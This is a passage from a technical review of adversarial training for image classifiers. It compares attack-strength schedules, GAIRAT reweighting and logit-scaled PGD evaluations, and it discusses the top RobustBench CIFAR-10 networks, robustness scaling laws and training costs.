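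Sitawarin and colleagues report that standard training failed on MNIST at budgets of 0.35 or more, whichever optimiser, learning rate or random seed they tried. But Liu, Salzmann and colleagues had trained a different small network at a constant budget of 0.4, and it kept at least 80% accuracy under each of their attacks. The failure therefore depends on the network and training settings, and a schedule isn't the only way to avoid it.

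### Do schedules help mainly where standard training fails?

The MNIST result suggests that strength-based schedules hold up under stronger attacks, and Imagenette gives some support. On Imagenette with a budget of 16/255, standard training reached only 49.10% clean accuracy. H-SAT raised clean accuracy by 20 points and robust accuracy by 7.5 points. The Imagenette figures are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests a test set of 2,000 images and a standard error of about one point, so H-SAT's gains are well beyond sampling noise.

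The CIFAR-10 results don't fit this pattern. Standard training also had low clean accuracy at 24/255 (41.68%), but it was the most robust method at both larger budgets. The stationary-score schedule lowered both clean and robust accuracy, even though its threshold now reached zero by epoch 50.

MNIST with a budget of 0.3 is an exception in the other direction. Standard training worked, but the stationary-score schedule was 6.8 points more robust. The baseline may have been weak, since Croce and Hein measured 88.5% accuracy under AutoAttack for the network that Mądry and colleagues released. The gain over that network would be 3.7 points.

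Sitawarin and colleagues argue that their schedules help more as the task gets harder. On CIFAR-10, this is true only of clean accuracy. On the small network, P-SAT's advantage in clean accuracy grew from 3.3 points at 8/255 to 10.9 points at 24/255, but its deficit in robust accuracy also grew, from 0.7 to 3.0 points.

Part of their case rests on the sum of clean and robust accuracy, which can be highest for a network with no robustness. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Its sum of 94.78 is higher than any in the table for CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where P-SAT leads with 89.41. A better test of the trade-off would be to train standard networks at several smaller budgets and check whether any of them matches P-SAT on both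 measures.

The proposed explanation for the gains, a smoother loss surface, also has weak support. Measured by the largest eigenvalue, P-SAT had the smoothest surface late in training on CIFAR-10. But the gap between its robust accuracy on training and test images was 2.33 points, almost the same as the 2.42 points for standard training. H-SAT's surface was less smooth than P-SAT's, yet its gap was smaller, at 2.08 points.

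### Methods that stop attacks early

Friendly Adversarial Training, which stops an attack at or soon after the network's first mistake, does poorly under AutoAttack. In Jia and colleagues' tests, a WideResNet trained this way scored 47.48%, 4.2 points below standard adversarial training with early stopping, though its clean accuracy was 2.8 points higher. Against this stronger baseline, the method appears to trade robustness for clean accuracy, whereas *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, which introduced it, concluded that robustness need not come at the expense of clean accuracy.

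Yu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they weakened the examples that were hardest for networks. When they repeated the experiment with AWP, weakening these examples raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 55.54% to 56.97% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 49.96% to 48.38%.

Strengthening the other examples was safer, but PGD overstated its benefits too. Without AWP, all 19 tested combinations of maximum budget and minimum loss beat standard training under PGD-20 at the best checkpoint, but only eight did under AutoAttack. The reported gain of 0.6 points is the best of these 19 results, so a new test would probably show a smaller gain.

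### Geometry-aware reweighting

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which uses the number of attack steps to decide how much each example counts. The examples themselves can come from ordinary full-strength PGD. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) gives the objective as

$$\min_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \omega(x_i,y_i)\,\ell\big(f(\tilde x_i),y_i\big)$$

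Here $\tilde x_i$ is the adversarial example and ω is its weight. The more steps PGD needs to fool the network on an image, the lower the weight, and the weights are rescaled to average one. As a hypothetical example, suppose PGD fools the network on one image after a single step, giving a raw weight of 0.9, and fails on another after all ten steps, giving 0.1. Rescaling turns these into 1.8 and 0.2, so the first image counts nine times as much as the second.

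GAIRAT weights training images to stop well-defended ones from dominating late training. In standard training, the number of well-defended images jumped when the learning rate fell at epoch 30, so GAIRAT keeps all weights equal for the first 30 epochs and varies them afterwards. The GAIRAT paper reports lower error on adversarial test images and reduced robust overfitting.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) then tested a GAIRAT network against a slightly modified PGD attack, which multiplies the network's output scores by ten before computing the loss. This doesn't change the network's answers, but it can change the direction of the attack. The table compares accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with a budget of 0.031. PGD+ takes 40 steps from each of five random starts. The unscaled figures come from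 the original papers.

| Training | PGD-20 | PGD+ | PGD-20, scaled | PGD+, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.73 | 46.08 | 52.61 | 49.96 |
| Friendly | 46.79 | 45.80 | 68.63 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 50.32 | 43.89 | 43.27 |

Scaling made the attack weaker against the other two networks but much stronger against GAIRAT. When each network faces its most damaging attack, GAIRAT falls from first place to last, with 43.27% accuracy compared with 46.08% for standard training. Increasing the PGD steps to 200 had hardly affected GAIRAT's accuracy, so a longer attack would not have revealed the problem.

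The gradient of the scaled loss helps explain the effect. If $z_i$ is the score for class i and α is the scaling factor, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x\ell_\alpha=\alpha\sum_{i\ne y}p_i^{(\alpha)}\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Each term pushes the image towards one wrong class, and $p_i^{(\alpha)}$ is that class's probability after scaling. If the scores of two wrong classes differ by 0.3, the push towards the higher-scoring class gets 1.35 times as much weight as the other without scaling, and 20 times as much with α = 10. The scaled attack therefore concentrates on the wrong class with the highest score.

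Hitaj and colleagues, citing Croce and Hein, suggest that multiplying GAIRAT's scores restores gradients that were too small. But Croce and Hein fixed vanishing gradients by dividing the scores, and multiplying them makes a confident network's gradients vanish sooner. It seems more likely that GAIRAT's scores were so close together that ordinary PGD pushed toward several classes at once. Measuring the gaps between the scores would settle which explanation is right.

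Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, but RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, lists a result for a GAIRAT network trained with extra images. Its accuracy was 59.64%, according to a copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website. A network of the same design from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 paper that supplied the extra images, had 59.53%. Reweighting therefore seems to have added about 0.1 percentage points, with a training budget slightly below 8/255.

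### The most robust CIFAR-10 networks

*VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks, published between 2018 and 2024, on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for a budget of 8/255. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) still ranks first on that list. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024) and *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025) both report higher accuracy under AutoAttack.

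| Work | Main change | Attack used in training | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic images and a larger WideResNet | 10 PGD steps throughout | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | Vision transformer, 50 million synthetic images, longer training | 10 steps throughout | 74.97% |
| Amini and colleagues | Altered activations in an already trained network | No further training | 75.28% |

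None of the three adds a strength schedule. The first two use the TRADES loss with a fixed attack, and most of their robustness comes from data and scale. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. Its accuracy under 40 PGD steps rose from 56.85% with only the original CIFAR-10 images to 73.77% with 90% synthetic images. That gain of about 17 points is far larger than any gain from a schedule on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

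Plentiful data also weakens one of the main arguments for schedules, that they reduce robust overfitting. Wu and colleagues didn't use early stopping, yet their networks kept improving with longer training. The smaller transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 71.31% after 2,000 epochs to 72.52% after 6,000.

Bartoldson and colleagues also derived scaling laws, which predict a network's loss from its size and its training data:

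$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. B′ and E′ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, and A, α and β are fitted constants. Every run used the same attack, so the formula has no term for attack strength and can't show whether a schedule would help at this scale.

The laws predict that accuracy will level off near 90% no matter how much computation is used for training. In a small study, people also correctly labelled only about 90% of the images that AutoAttack had altered, because some no longer looked like their original class. Part of the gap between the predicted limit and 100% therefore comes from test images that no longer match their labels.

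The highest figure in the table may overstate robustness. Amini and colleagues raised a leading network's accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% by replacing internal values close to their average with the average itself. This replacement has zero gradient near the average, where values are most common, so it can mislead gradient-based attacks, as rounding pixel values does. AutoAttack's random search doesn't need gradients, but it is usually weaker than gradient-based attacks against adversarially trained networks. A more convincing test would use attacks that ignore the replacement when they compute gradients.

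### Training costs

Sitawarin and colleagues trained P-SAT on one Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card in about 6 hours for the small CIFAR network and 24 hours for the large one. Such a card can do at most about 10^18 arithmetic operations in 24 hours. Training the network by Bartoldson and colleagues took over 10^21 operations, at least a thousand times as many.

Wu and colleagues used a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. At their reported speeds, with 50,000 images per epoch, their smaller transformer took about 2.6 hours to train for 2,000 epochs, and their best one took about 43 hours to train for 10,000.

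At this scale, saving computation may be a better reason to use a schedule than improving accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, so each attack step adds about 0.8 of an ordinary training step. A schedule that averaged five attack steps would take only five times as much, a reduction of 44%. Without changing the attack, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less training computation by choosing better sizes for the network and the dataset.
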